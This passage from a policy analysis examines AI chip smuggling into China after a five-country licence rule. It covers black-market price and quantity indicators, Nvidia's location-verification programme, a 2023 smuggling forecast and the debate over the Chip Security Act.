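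| Buyers use substitutes | Nvidia's licensed sales to China or American companies' rentals to Chinese customers grow, while black-market prices fall | Licensed sales stay near zero and Chinese companies lose rental contracts | Beijing's import decisions; new American laws |

Black-market prices are useful only together with quantities. If smugglers lose their suppliers, prices should rise and fewer chips should reach China. If buyers find substitutes, prices and quantities should both fall. If the trade only changes countries, quantities should stay about the same and prices should rise by roughly the cost of the extra middlemen. A rise in both would suggest that demand has grown, perhaps because the control on data centres has pushed some renters back to smuggled hardware.

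There is little data on either. Downing reported a price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack shortly before the rule, but the price had already surged by then. C4ADS found only 56 restricted chips in about seven months of Chinese procurement records, so a similar search in 2027 could not show whether a fall was real or due to chance.

A drop in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia would be hard to interpret, because lawful buyers may be waiting for licences or may have given up and built elsewhere. Imports by American companies would help show whether a general slump in Malaysia's data-centre industry was the cause, since these companies face the same local conditions but are exempt from the licence requirement. If their imports keep growing while everyone else's fall, a slump is an unlikely explanation. BIS will receive reports on the exempt sales and could make this comparison, but outsiders could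 do so only if BIS published the totals.

Nvidia's own checks are the most serious confounder because they began at almost the same time as the rule, and some may have started earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A fall in smuggling through the region could therefore result from Nvidia's checks, the BIS rule or both. If Taiwan introduces new export controls, they would be another possible cause.

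New prosecutions in 2027 will not show which forecast is right, because most will concern schemes that began before the rule. If BIS added a country and explained why, that would be a clearer sign that diversion had moved. If it again gave no evidence, the addition might only reflect the same expectation that produced the original list.

### A forecast from 2023

Researchers have tried to anticipate chip smuggling before. In October 2023 Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *AI Chip Smuggling into China*. They thought smuggling was still limited but could grow much larger. They considered small purchases by many shell companies and large purchases by a few buyers. Their proposals included a chip registry, random checks on buyers and a licence requirement for important third countries.

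The study correctly described two smuggling methods, small purchases and large ones. C4ADS later documented many small shipments, and the Super Micro case involved a very large buyer. Large buyers accounted for far more of the volume. The study deserves only moderate credit for describing both methods, because small and large purchases together cover most of the ways to buy anything.

It was also right that smuggling could grow. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled in 2025. But a claim that something could grow is hard to prove wrong, and a much smaller increase would also have fit this one. The United States adopted a version of the licence requirement three years later. That is a sign that officials came to share the concern about third countries, but it is not yet evidence that the measure works.

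### Checks on where a chip is

Regulators writing a licence rule for five countries have to anticipate where smugglers will go, but a location check doesn't depend on that forecast because it tests whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. The usual method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from a computer at a known place. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a computer there, and its owner could add to that delay but couldn't reduce it below the minimum.

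EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses such delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the chips in use, since the main designers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not southern Malaysia from Singapore.

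The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills before Congress, would require the Commerce Department to mandate location checks or another security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists location signals, inspections and statements by companies among the options.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 8, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft defence bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

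The chip industry has objected mainly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the objection less convincing, although software for cooperative customers is easier to build than a mechanism that smugglers cannot disable.

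Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. A data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports this objection. However, inspections are only one option in the bill, and the Commerce Department could make them random. A location check would also have exposed the replicas, because they did not work and could not have responded.

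A chip that stops responding is a harder problem, because it may have broken down, its owner may have disconnected it for security, or it may be on its way to China. Supporters can reply that inspectors would at least know which data centre to visit and roughly when the chip stopped responding. Investigators usually lack that date now, and forecasters need it to tell whether a server moved before or after a closure.

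Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A server in Johor used only by a customer in Shanghai would pass every time, so checks on rentals would still depend on what providers know about their customers.

Rehman also criticises the bill's deadlines. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the mechanisms. If the final text keeps that deadline and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027. Most of the first year under the five-country rule would then pass without the requirement, and any earlier effect of location checks would have to come from Nvidia's own programme.
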